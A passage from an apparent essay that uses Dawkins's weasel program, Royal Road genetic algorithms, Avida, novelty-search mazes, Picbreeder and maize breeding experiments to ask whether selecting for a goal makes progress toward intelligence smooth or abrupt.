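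Yudkowsky's picture of the human mind relies on this kind of dependence. In one sketch, he supposed that chimpanzees had perception, concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and that adding reflection (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking) produced a human. On his view, general intelligence starts to work once enough of these pieces are combined. Whether a breeder could have avoided the jump depends on how the pieces interact, and his sketch allows at least two possibilities.

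Suppose the five parts are useless for culture unless all of them are present. They can arrive in 120 orders, and in every order the score stays at zero until the last part arrives. Selecting for culture earlier would not change this, and it would leave the breeder with no guidance along the way.

Suppose instead that reflection makes the other parts useful for culture, so an animal with reflection scores one point for each other part it has, and an animal without it scores nothing. Perception and memory are useful to animals anyway, so natural selection might add reflection last, and the score would then leap from 0 to 4. If a breeder obtained reflection first, the score would rise from 0 to 4 one point at a time as she added the other parts, and she would end up with the same mind. On a logarithmic scale her early gains would look larger than her later ones, but they would still come one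 part at a time.

In his essay, Christiano makes a similar argument about universality, his term for a system's ability to keep learning on its own without a fixed ceiling. If universality is extremely useful, he wrote, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as early as possible. The first universal systems would then be weak in other respects, so they would have less latent ability for universality to release. Yudkowsky called it very plausible that generality will first arrive in a system less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, but he did not think smooth progress would follow. Such a system might already be far better than any early human at memorising patterns in data, and its developers might quickly give it a hundred times more computing power. Early universality produces a small jump only if the system's other abilities are still weak and grow slowly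 afterwards.

### What would settle it

To show that the jump came from the route evolution took, Christiano's side needs a sequence of animals, each slightly different from the last, in which culture improves steadily on a graded metric and each improvement is large enough for a breeder to detect. The fact that evolution selected for other things is not enough. Such a sequence probably exists if early teaching or imitation helps even an animal with a poor memory. The case is much weaker if teaching is useless without language and language is useless without several other abilities.

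The small changes that turned something like a chimpanzee into a human acted on a brain that already had tens of millions of years of primate evolution behind it. The same changes might have done very little for a simpler animal. To show that the landscape caused the jump, Yudkowsky would have to show that most progress also falls within one narrow stretch on routes that develop the abilities in other orders, and a single history can't show that, however abrupt it was.

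## What do simulations show when partial success is or is not rewarded?

A computer can simulate evolution hundreds of times from the same starting point towards the same goal, changing only what selection rewards. The best-known simulation of this kind is a small program the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It starts with 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space, and makes many copies with occasional errors. It then compares the copies with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and breeds the next generation from the closest one. In the run Dawkins published, the program reached the full phrase after 43 generations.

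Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection is when it accumulates small successes than when it has to wait for the whole phrase to appear by chance. He also warned that the program is misleading as a model of nature, because it judges every copy by its resemblance to a distant target. "Evolution has no long-term goal", he wrote. The program uses a distance reward, so it resembles Ngo's breeder more than natural selection. This makes it convenient for studying how a breeder's scoring affects the smoothness of her progress.

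### One phrase, scored in different ways

If the computer draws new random characters for all 28 positions in every generation and only the finished phrase counts, it needs 27^28 draws on average, or about 1.2 × 10^40, because each character has 27 possible values. At ten million draws a second, that would take about 4 × 10^25 years. As with random guesses at the combination lock, the number of correct characters stays around one until it jumps, here to 28.

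Now suppose that the computer keeps every correct letter and redraws only the wrong ones. The chance that a given letter is still wrong after r generations is (26/27)^r, so the chance that the whole phrase is complete by then is:

[1 − (26/27)^r]^28

The mean time to completion under this formula is about 105 generations. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, derive a close approximation for a phrase of L letters drawn from an alphabet of K, where ln is the natural logarithm:

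mean ≈ (ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2

With L = 28 and K = 27, this gives 104 generations. Half the letters are correct by about generation 18, when (26/27)^r falls to one half. The phrase gains about one letter a generation at first, then progress slows as fewer wrong letters remain. When only one is left, correcting it takes 27 generations on average.

A third rule gives credit only for complete blocks of four letters. The computer keeps a block once all four letters are right, and otherwise redraws all four. The chance of getting a particular block right in one draw is 1 in 27^4, or 1 in 531,441. With seven blocks missing, the first arrives after about 531,441/7 ≈ 76,000 generations. The next takes about 531,441/6 ≈ 89,000, and so on until the last, which takes 531,441. The total is:

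531,441 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ≈ 1.4 million generations

The same calculation works for blocks of other sizes.

| Letters in each rewarded block | Number of steps | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 |
| 2 | 14 | 2,370 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.4 million |
| 7 | 4 | 22 billion |
| 14 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| 28 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

Every row has the same goal, and the computer selects for it from the first generation. Larger blocks make the search slower and more abrupt. In one generation, the last block of four letters adds a sixth of all the progress made before it, while the last single letter adds only a twenty-seventh.

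Wilf and Ewens were answering the claim that evolution has not had enough time to produce complex species. They treat the letters as 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of improving in a round, and the leading term of their formula gives about 390 rounds for all of them to improve. This is a good answer to someone who assumes that all the improvements must arrive together, but it depends on each improved gene helping its carrier whatever the state of the other genes. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the abilities behind civilisation meet that condition.

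Unlike the letter-by-letter rule, Dawkins's own program doesn't protect correct letters. A copying error can spoil one, and the letter survives only if another copy still has it. Suppose each letter has a 5 per cent chance of changing and the phrase is one letter short. With 100 copies, practically every generation includes a copy that has lost no correct letters, and about one generation in 21 completes the phrase. With ten copies, about one generation in 18 loses a letter, while only one in 200 or so completes the phrase, so the phrase would keep slipping back short of the goal. Rewarding each correct letter therefore isn't enough for steady progress, because selection also has to be strong enough to preserve the gains.

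### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, studied block rewards in a more realistic search. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds a population of candidate solutions. The population was 128 strings of 64 bits (ones and zeros), bred with random mutation and with crossover, in which two parents exchange segments. The goal was a string of 64 ones. Each complete block of eight ones scored 8 points, with bonuses for a complete pair of neighbouring blocks, for a complete half of the string and for the whole string. They called this scoring scheme a Royal Road because they expected crossover to combine the blocks and the population to reach the goal quickly.

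The population made the early steps quickly. Over 50 runs, the first complete block was nearly always present at the start, and the first complete pair appeared at generation 28 on average. The first complete half appeared at generation 152 and the whole string at generation 590, so the last step took about three quarters of the time. Without crossover, the search took 1,022 generations.

When the team then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, the average fell from 590 generations to 427, although they had expected the search to slow down. With the bonuses, a string with a complete pair scored 32 points and a string with one block scored 8. Descendants of the higher-scoring string took over the population within a few generations, and they inherited any zeros it had elsewhere. Useful blocks in other strings were lost, and the population had to find them again. Mitchell and colleagues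 thought that longer strings or different bonuses might reverse the result.

This differs from the weasel phrase, where more credit always helped. A breeder who gives a very large reward for the first sign of culture could lose variation that she needs later. However, the experiment compared the time to reach the goal, and both scoring rules kept the reward for single blocks. It therefore doesn't show that coarser credit makes progress smoother.

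A later experiment in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, used only the eight blocks, with no bonuses. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations, each scoring one string, to reach the goal. A much simpler program needed 6,179. It flipped one randomly chosen bit of a single string at a time and kept the change unless it lowered the score. Two stricter programs, which accepted only improvements, never reached the goal within 256,000 evaluations.

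The stricter programs failed because most single flips leave the score unchanged. If a block has five of its eight ones, no single flip completes it, so none of the eight nearest alternatives scores higher. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that a program can explore such a plateau of equal scores if it accepts changes that leave the score the same. The successful program spent most of its time wandering among equally scored alternatives, even though the goal and the scoring never changed.

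Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how long the search should take. Finding a block of eight takes about 301 evaluations if every flip falls inside it. As more blocks are completed, more flips fall in finished blocks, where they only do damage and the program rejects them. When one block is left, only an eighth of the flips can help. The total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8), or about 6,550 evaluations, which is close to the measured figure. Each block adds the same 8 points, but the first takes about 300 evaluations to find and the last takes about 2,400.

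### Why the score stays flat and then jumps

Crutchfield and van Nimwegen named this pattern epochal evolution, in which the average score stays steady for long periods and improves in brief bursts. Their 1999 paper, *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, illustrates it with strings of 30 bits divided into three blocks of ten. A string scores one point for each complete block. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, only one scores three points, 3,069 score two, about 3.1 million score one, and the other 99.7 per cent score zero.

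In the run they describe, a population of 250 strings scored zero until about generation 20, when a string with one complete block appeared and its descendants took over. The best score then stayed at 1 until about generation 60 and at 2 until about generation 170, when the finished string appeared. Its descendants had spread through the population by generation 200.

Crutchfield and van Nimwegen attribute the flat periods to large connected regions of strings with equal scores, rather than to Wright's local peaks and valleys. A population can move through such a region one mutation at a time without any change in fitness. A few places in the region, which they call portals, are one mutation away from a higher score. The population usually has to drift through most of the region before one of its members reaches a portal.

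By a rough calculation, the last wait in their example should be around a hundred generations, which is about how long it was in the published run. The unfinished block has 1,024 possible patterns, and ten of them have nine bits right, so about one string in 100 is next to a portal. With a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent per bit, a copy of such a string has about a 0.4 per cent chance of correcting the last bit without spoiling anything else. In a population of 250, this gives a chance of about 1 per cent in each generation. The estimate ignores the resemblance between relatives, which makes a real population search less widely than 250 unrelated strings would.

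Mutation also keeps the average score below the best. A string with two complete blocks has twenty bits to preserve, and mutation changes at least one of them in about one copy in ten. Selection removes the damaged copies about as fast as mutation produces them. In *Statistical dynamics of the Royal Road genetic algorithm*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) turned this account into a mathematical theory with predictions including how stable each flat period is and how fast the bursts are. They report that its predictions agree very well with the simulations.

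*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* describes runs in which a population had to cross a valley of lower fitness before each improvement, and the fitness curves again showed long flat periods and short bursts. Fitness curves alone therefore don't show whether a population was drifting across a region of equal fitness or held on a peak. The time needed also varies widely between runs. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, which uses a closely related scoring rule, 500 runs with four blocks of ten bits took an average of 190,000 evaluations each, with a standard deviation of 100,000.

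These results show that Christiano's rule that selection produces continuous change in its target metric does not always hold. In the Royal Road runs, the target metric is the score, and it rises in jumps even though selection acts on it throughout. The researchers built the jumps into the score, but a breeder who can recognise an ability only when it is complete is selecting on the same kind of score.

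A finer measure of progress wouldn't show smoother improvement unless selection also used it. Selection ignores the contents of an unfinished block, so mutation keeps the number of ones near five out of ten. An observer who counted the ones while the score was flat wouldn't see the improvement coming, because the count fluctuates and reaches ten only at the end. A breeder who wants smoother progress therefore has to select on a graded metric as well as record it.

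### Digital organisms with and without simpler rewards

The blocks in a Royal Road have no uses apart from the goal. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied a case where earlier abilities can be useful in themselves and can also supply parts for later ones. They used Avida, a software platform in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program begins with 50 instructions. Fifteen copy the program, and the other 35 do nothing. A population holds up to 3,600 programs, and each new copy replaces a neighbour or its own parent.

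A program needs "energy" to execute its instructions. It gets more energy by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings, which lets it copy itself faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they agree. The programs' only logic instruction is "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nand operations in the right arrangement, and a program gets a reward for it only if all 32 bits of the answer are correct.

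In the standard environment, performing a function multiplied a program's energy supply. The multiplier was 2 for the two easiest functions, which need one nand operation each, and it doubled with each additional operation needed, up to 32 for EQU. The researchers also ran populations in which one or two of the eight simpler functions earned nothing, and others in which only EQU earned anything.

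| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

All 50 populations rewarded only for the end state failed, even though they tried more programs than populations in the standard environment. They averaged 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the original length, so the extra attempts helped very little without rewards for partial success. The 50 failures do not prove that success was impossible. They are reasonably consistent with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent, which is still far below the 46 per cent in the standard environment.

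The middle row matters for a breeder who has to guess which abilities lead to civilisation. The researchers tried all 36 ways of removing one or two of the simpler rewards, and in each case at least one of ten populations evolved EQU. The overall share of populations that evolved it fell from 46 to 34 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A set of precursor rewards can apparently leave out a useful ability without much harm, at least when there are several others to build on. The experiment did not include rewards that lead a population away from the goal.

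Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to be built this way. That is a fair defence of evolutionary theory, but the experiment can't show whether culture has useful parts of this kind, and Yudkowsky doubts that it does.

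### The sudden arrival of EQU

Even in the populations with all nine rewards, EQU appeared suddenly. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program that performed it differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. One of these programs had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Evolution had added 27 of those 35 since the original ancestor, and 26 of the 27 were in place before any program in the line performed EQU.

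These parts could accumulate because many of them were already being rewarded with energy, and 22 of the 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. The parts of a Royal Road block don't accumulate this way because they aren't rewarded until the block is complete.

If progress is measured only by whether a program performs EQU, every successful population jumps, as with the open lock, and rewarding simpler functions only makes the jump more likely. Progress can instead be measured by the difficulty of the hardest function a program performs, counted in nand operations. With all nine functions rewarded, selection could favour each level from one to five. At least half of the parents of the first EQU programs performed seven or eight of the simpler functions, which must include at least one of difficulty four, so in those cases EQU was a step from four to five. If only EQU were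 rewarded, selection would not favour any level between zero and five.

Fitness, which selection acts on in Avida, still rose in a large step. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the mutation that produced EQU multiplied the rewards by 32 but also destroyed a function worth a factor of 4, for a net eightfold gain in one generation. So rewards for simpler functions made the route to EQU more gradual without making every step small. A finer scale that also rewarded answers with most of the 32 bits correct might have reduced the last step further, but programs that give such answers are not necessarily close to a working one.

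All three environments rewarded EQU, so the experiment does not directly compare a search that aims at EQU with one that is blind to it. That comparison would need an environment that rewarded the simpler functions but not EQU. The 23 lineages that evolved EQU hint at what would happen there. The mutation that produced EQU usually damaged something else, and in 20 of the lineages it would have lowered the program's fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. Rewards for simpler functions could therefore bring a blind search close to EQU, but selection would then usually remove the program that reached it. In this case, rewarding EQU itself mattered mostly at the last step.

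In the same population, the line of descent leading to the first EQU program had 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps had small effects, but the one just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that damaged design. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it, so the mutation was needed for EQU in that program.

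They found the same dependence in two other populations, for a total of three out of 23. A breeder who discarded every animal that was worse than its parents would have blocked these three routes. She might still have found another, since the successful lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps and no single simpler function was essential to all of them.

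## When does aiming at the goal block the way to it?

Dawkins's program for breeding a *Hamlet* phrase works because a correct letter stays correct whatever happens to the others. In other problems, the designs that score closest to the goal lead away from the route that reaches it. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms call this deception. They use "stepping stone" for an intermediate design from which a search can reach the goal, whether or not it resembles the goal.

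### A dead end near the exit

Suppose robots start ten metres south of a maze's exit. A corridor runs straight towards the exit but stops at a wall two metres short of it. The only open route goes 12 metres east, ten north and 12 back west. A breeder lets each robot drive, measures the straight-line distance from where it stops to the exit, and breeds from the robots that finish nearest.

The breeder's distance reward does harm here. Robots that drive straight at the exit finish in a dead end two metres from it. A robot on the open route is 15.6 metres from the exit at the first corner, and it has to cover more than 24 metres before it scores better than a robot that never moved. To beat the robots in the dead end, it must cover more than 32 of the route's 34 metres. The breeder discards robots that cover less, so one robot would have to make nearly the whole journey at once to be kept. The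 dead end is a local peak like the ones Wright described, but it exists only because the breeder scores robots by their distance from the exit.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried ignoring the exit altogether. Their method, novelty search, favours robots that finish where few others have finished. It gives a design x the score:

novelty of x = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

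Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k designs that behave most like x. The program looks for them in the current population and in an archive of earlier designs that were highly novel when they appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is its final position, and dist is the squared distance between two positions. With k set to 3, a robot in the crowded dead end with neighbours 1, 1 and 2 metres away scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot alone at the first corner, with neighbours 5, 6 and 7 metres away, scores about 37, so the program breeds from it. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

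Lehman and Stanley tested this in two mazes, using simulated robots that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. A neural network steered each robot, and evolution could add neurons and connections to it. They compared selecting for novelty, for closeness to the exit, and at random, with up to 250,000 robots per run. Both mazes had misleading dead ends, but only the hard one forced robots to pass through areas that scored much worse on closeness to the exit.

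| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| For novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| For closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Aiming at the goal does more harm when the score is more misleading. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than picking parents at random. (The paper gives three successes for closeness in this maze, but a later passage gives four.) In the medium maze, it worked much better than random picking, but it needed about 56,000 robots on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

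Selecting for closeness to the goal also failed in a later test. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, rebuilt the mazes and used a simpler network of fixed size. Selection for closeness solved the hard maze in none of 50 runs. Novelty search solved it in 23, so its near-perfect record in the original experiment seems to have depended on details of the setup. Herel and colleagues' own method, which scattered rewards at random around the maze and gave each one to the first robot to collect it, solved the maze in 35 runs.

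Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, with distance travelled in 15 seconds as the goal. A robot that topples as far forward as possible may beat one that has begun to swing its legs usefully but falls sooner. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.0 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, compared with 2.9 and 6.8 metres when selecting for distance.

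These results don't make novelty search a model of natural selection. Lehman and Stanley say there is no evidence that evolution explicitly selects for novelty, although an organism that finds a new way to live may escape competition. The maze experiments also had no condition that selected robots for something different but useful, such as saving energy, and then counted how many reached the exit. Such a condition would be a closer parallel to Ngo's question.

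### When there is too much room to wander

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could then drive off into empty space, where there was always somewhere new to stop, and only five of 100 runs found the exit. Selection for closeness to the exit found it in two of 100. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) describes this as a general weakness of novelty search, which can spend most of its effort on behaviours that never lead to anything good when very many behaviours are possible. A breeder who kept every monkey that did something new would have this problem severely, since most of the ways a monkey can be unusual have nothing to do with civilisation.

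Novelty search also gets help from its designers. Lehman and Stanley gave the program some knowledge of mazes by defining a robot's behaviour as its final position. When they used distance from the exit instead, two robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from it, and only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Using coarser positions hurt performance less. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, novelty search still solved it, but needed about three times as many robots.

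### Keeping the goal in view

Many researchers have therefore combined novelty with a goal. A method called MAP-Elites sorts designs into bins by behaviour and keeps the best performer in each bin. Under MAP-Elites, the robot at the first corner of the 34-metre maze would not have to compete with the robots in the dead end.

Some other ways of combining novelty and performance lose stepping stones by accident. In an example from Meyerson and Miikkulainen, four designs lie at 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a scale of behaviour, and the middle two perform much better than the outer two. A rule that gives equal weight to novelty and performance must discard one design. It discards the one at 11, which is almost a duplicate of the one at 10. But if the last design lies at 22 instead of 21, the same rule discards the design at 0, a possible stepping stone, and the range of behaviours shrinks from 22 to 12.

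Their remedy is to let one design displace another only if its lead in performance is at least as large as the difference between the two designs' behaviours. A new algorithm based on this rule did better than existing ones on problems with useful stepping stones. But combining novelty with a goal isn't always an improvement. Lehman and Stanley cite a study by Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while also rewarding closeness to the exit gave more exact solutions.

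A better measure of progress can also remove the deception. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, placed invisible waypoints along the correct route through each maze and scored robots by:

score = n + (1 − d)

Here n is the number of waypoints a robot has passed, and d is the share of the distance to the next waypoint that it still has to cover. This score is a precursor reward. In the hard maze, search with this reward needed about 27,000 robots on average and novelty search needed about 33,000, while selection for straight-line closeness succeeded in only four of 30 runs. The search can therefore aim at the exit without harm if its score follows the route, but someone has to know the route. Lehman and Stanley argue that for ambitious goals it may be impossible to identify the stepping stones in advance,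 and a breeder who wants civilisation may well have this problem.

In the same paper, Woolley and Stanley also let six people do the selecting. Each person looked at the paths of a dozen robots, picked promising ones, and then chose whether to breed from them directly, run a short novelty search from them, or optimise them for closeness. The six people solved the hard maze with about 7,500 robots and 32 choices on average, and chose the novelty search more than half the time.

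This experiment comes closest to the situation of Ngo's breeder, who also has to recognise progress when she sees it. Her task is harder, because the people in the experiment could see the whole maze. But the search guided by waypoints was also given the route, and it needed over three times as many robots. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed subtler signs, such as a robot doubling back before rejoining the right path.

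### Pictures that nobody had asked for

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each point's shade from its position. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors could publish their results for others to breed further. The site as a whole had no target, but its users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a butterfly, a car and a skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

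Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether the same evolutionary program could find such pictures again if it selected for them. They took six pictures from the site and ran the program automatically 20 times for each, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations. The program selected the pictures whose shading best matched the target's, point by point.

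| Target picture | Generations taken on Picbreeder | Aimed runs that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

Woolley and Stanley argue that the program's similarity measure does not explain its failures. They say a stricter measure would make the results worse, because the early ancestors of these pictures look nothing like them. They also checked the measure on the Simple target by giving the program the right network layout, so that it only had to find the strengths of five connections. The program then succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

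The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers picked their targets from pictures that visitors had already found. There is no reason to think visitors would find the Skull again if they started over with no target. Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible to breed again from scratch, even for a person who is trying to. Both methods may therefore have a tiny chance of reaching this particular skull. Picbreeder reliably produced interesting pictures of some kind, and Woolley and Stanley suggest judging it by that.

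So it matters how broad the goal is. Ngo's breeder would presumably accept any technological civilisation, which is more like wanting any recognisable picture than wanting the Skull. That breadth makes it less surprising that a process could reach the goal without aiming at it. It also gives the breeder more freedom, since she doesn't have to reject animals that don't resemble humans.

### The same skull by direct training

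A different method of aiming at the Skull does work. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers, gave it random connection strengths, and trained it to draw the Skull using gradient descent, a form of the steepest descent mentioned earlier. The result looked identical to the original, though training failed on the network's original, irregular layout. Aiming at the Skull therefore doesn't always block the way to it, and the earlier failures show a weakness of one kind of search with one kind of score.

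The two networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, largely the same parts drew both halves of the face, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork in which the two sides became symmetrical only at the last layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. Some changes to the Picbreeder network altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink while still leaving it looking like a skull, whereas changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

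Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training for a single fixed target tends to produce this kind of disorder, and that the disorder makes later learning harder. They don't claim that Picbreeder's search is a better method. The two networks were also produced with different methods as well as different goals, since evolution grew one from a small network and gradient descent trained the other at full size.

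The 2011 experiment used the same evolutionary program with and without a target. Its successful copies of the Crescent averaged about 26 connections, compared with seven in the original. This suggests that the target made the networks more cumbersome. However, the aimed runs also lasted hundreds of times longer, which gave mutation more time to add parts. If the hypothesis is right, a breeder who selects hard for a few visible signs of culture might get animals that pass her tests but are a poor basis for further progress.

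### Programs that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it edit files and run programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one such agent, which modifies its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and adds new agents to an archive. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so an agent with a mediocre score can still have descendants.

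*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) compares a system that keeps an archive of agents with a version that has no archive and always modifies the most recent agent. The version without an archive made very little progress on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

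This result supports keeping stepping stones, but it isn't evidence against having a goal, because both versions were aimed at raising the same test score. They differed in whether the search could go back to earlier agents. The version without an archive was also a weak comparison, since one bad change could spoil everything after it. Its failure doesn't show how a search that always started from the best agent so far would do.

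In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between how well an agent scores now and how much its line can still improve. Their system therefore guides its search with what the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a measure at the level of the clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. They report that after optimisation on one set of problems, and with a stronger language model, their best agent matched the top officially checked results of human-designed agents on a related set.

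A breeder could do something similar by keeping several families of monkeys and judging each by what its later generations achieve. She would be aiming at civilisation the whole time without having to guess which early abilities lead to it. But she would have to feed some unpromising families for many generations before she knew whether they were worth keeping.

### What the target metric does on an indirect route

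Nearly all of these results concern the chance of reaching a goal or the number of attempts it takes, so they give little evidence about whether progress is smooth. The 34-metre maze shows how a search can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose novelty search moves its leading robot two metres along the open route in each round, while other robots advance at the same pace into the dead end.

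| Round | Leader's progress along the route | Leader's distance from the exit | Closest that any robot has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 4 | 8 m | 12.8 m | 2 m |
| 6 | 12 m | 15.6 m | 2 m |
| 12 | 24 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| 16 | 32 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 17 | 34 m | 0 m | 0 m |

Progress along the route is perfectly steady. But the leader's distance from the exit grows at first and is no smaller after 12 rounds than at the start, so all of its net improvement by that measure comes in the last five rounds. The closest approach by any robot improves rapidly at first, then not at all for 12 rounds, until a robot reaches the exit.

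A breeder who rewarded waypoints would record the same distances for the leader if her robots moved at the same pace, because they would have to use the same corridors. Her waypoint score would rise steadily, but it is a different metric. If every route to a goal passes through designs that score worse on the target metric, no reward can make progress on that metric smooth. A precursor reward can still make the search faster and more likely to succeed. Shah's expectation that a shaped reward would give a more continuous path to civilisation therefore depends on whether some route steadily improves a graded measure of civilisation itself.

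The real maze runs may have been less regular than this example. A mutation changes how a robot steers, so a single one could take the robot round a corner and far down the next corridor. Lehman and Stanley's published progress curves can't show how often this happened, because each curve is an average over 40 runs.

Picbreeder's Eye gives the most direct comparison of smoothness, because a search with the target and a search without it both reached the picture. Without the target, a single user on the website reached it in 12 generations, and for about the first seven the pictures looked nothing like an eye. The one successful aimed run took 4,840 generations, and the intermediate pictures Woolley and Stanley printed from it already resembled the Eye. Resemblance to the target grew more gradually in the aimed search, as Ngo suggested it might. But that search took about 400 times as many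 generations, and the other 19 aimed runs failed.

This comparison covers only one run of each kind and was made by looking at pictures. The record is also gradual partly because of the selection rule. A program that selects for resemblance tends to discard pictures that look less like the target, so it would rarely complete a route like the user's. The aimed searches that succeed are therefore mostly those for which a gradual route existed.

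How smooth progress looks also depends on what is charted. The progress chart in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes a line for the best score that any agent in the archive has reached, which can never fall. The drops that Sakana AI describes appear only among the final agent's ancestors. Histories of technology usually chart the best machine so far, while accounts of human evolution follow a single line of descent. Comparing the two directly will tend to make technology look smoother, even if the searches behind them were equally uneven.

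## What happens when breeders and laboratories select for a trait directly?

In a simulation, the programmer decides how the parts of a design add up to a score. Real genes might act like the letters of Dawkins's phrase, each of which helps on its own, or like the blocks of a Royal Road, which add nothing to the score until they are complete. Breeding experiments can show how the genes behind a particular trait act. A breeder chooses the trait, measures it in every generation and breeds from the best, as Ngo's breeder would do with monkeys.

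### A century of selecting maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins, at the University of Illinois, measured the protein in ears of a maize variety called Burr's White. He bred one line from the ears with the most protein and another from those with the least, as *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* describes. The Illinois breeders went on selecting every year and kept a similar pair of lines for oil. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, they added no outside maize to the high lines in over 100 rounds. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the values at the start and after 100 generations.

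| Line | At the start | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 8–12% | 32% |
| Low protein | 8–12% | 4% |
| High oil | 4–6% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4–6% | 1% |

The high-protein line gained protein at a nearly constant rate. *The Effects of Selection*, a short notice from 1915, reports a rise from 10.9 to 14.83 per cent over what was probably seventeen years. That is a gain of 0.23 percentage points a year, and the line then averaged 0.21 points a year until generation 100. On a logarithmic scale, however, the rate halved, from about 1.8 to 0.9 per cent a year. These are averages over only two long intervals, but *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* also describes the response as steady over time.

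The low lines slowed down because oil and protein were nearing their lower limits. Oil content can't fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line had reached the least protein with which a seed can survive. The low lines still had genetic variation midway through the experiment, because protein and oil rose again quickly when the breeders reversed the direction of selection in some low-line plants after about 48 generations.

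Progress was gradual because many genes each had a small effect. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70, which showed that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between them. No region accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Two per cent of the 19-percentage-point difference at generation 100 would be less than 0.4 points. Even that gain would come gradually, because selection takes many generations to spread a gene variant through a population.

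When many genes affect a trait, selection can also take a line far beyond the plants it started from. Suppose 50 genes each have a high-oil and a low-oil version, equally common, and a plant carries one copy of each gene. (Real maize carries two.) The chance that a plant in the first generation has all 50 high-oil versions is about one in 10^15, so no breeder would find one. Selection can still produce such a plant by making each high-oil version a little more common every year. With only two or three genes, the best combination would already be growing in the first field, and oil content would soon stop rising.

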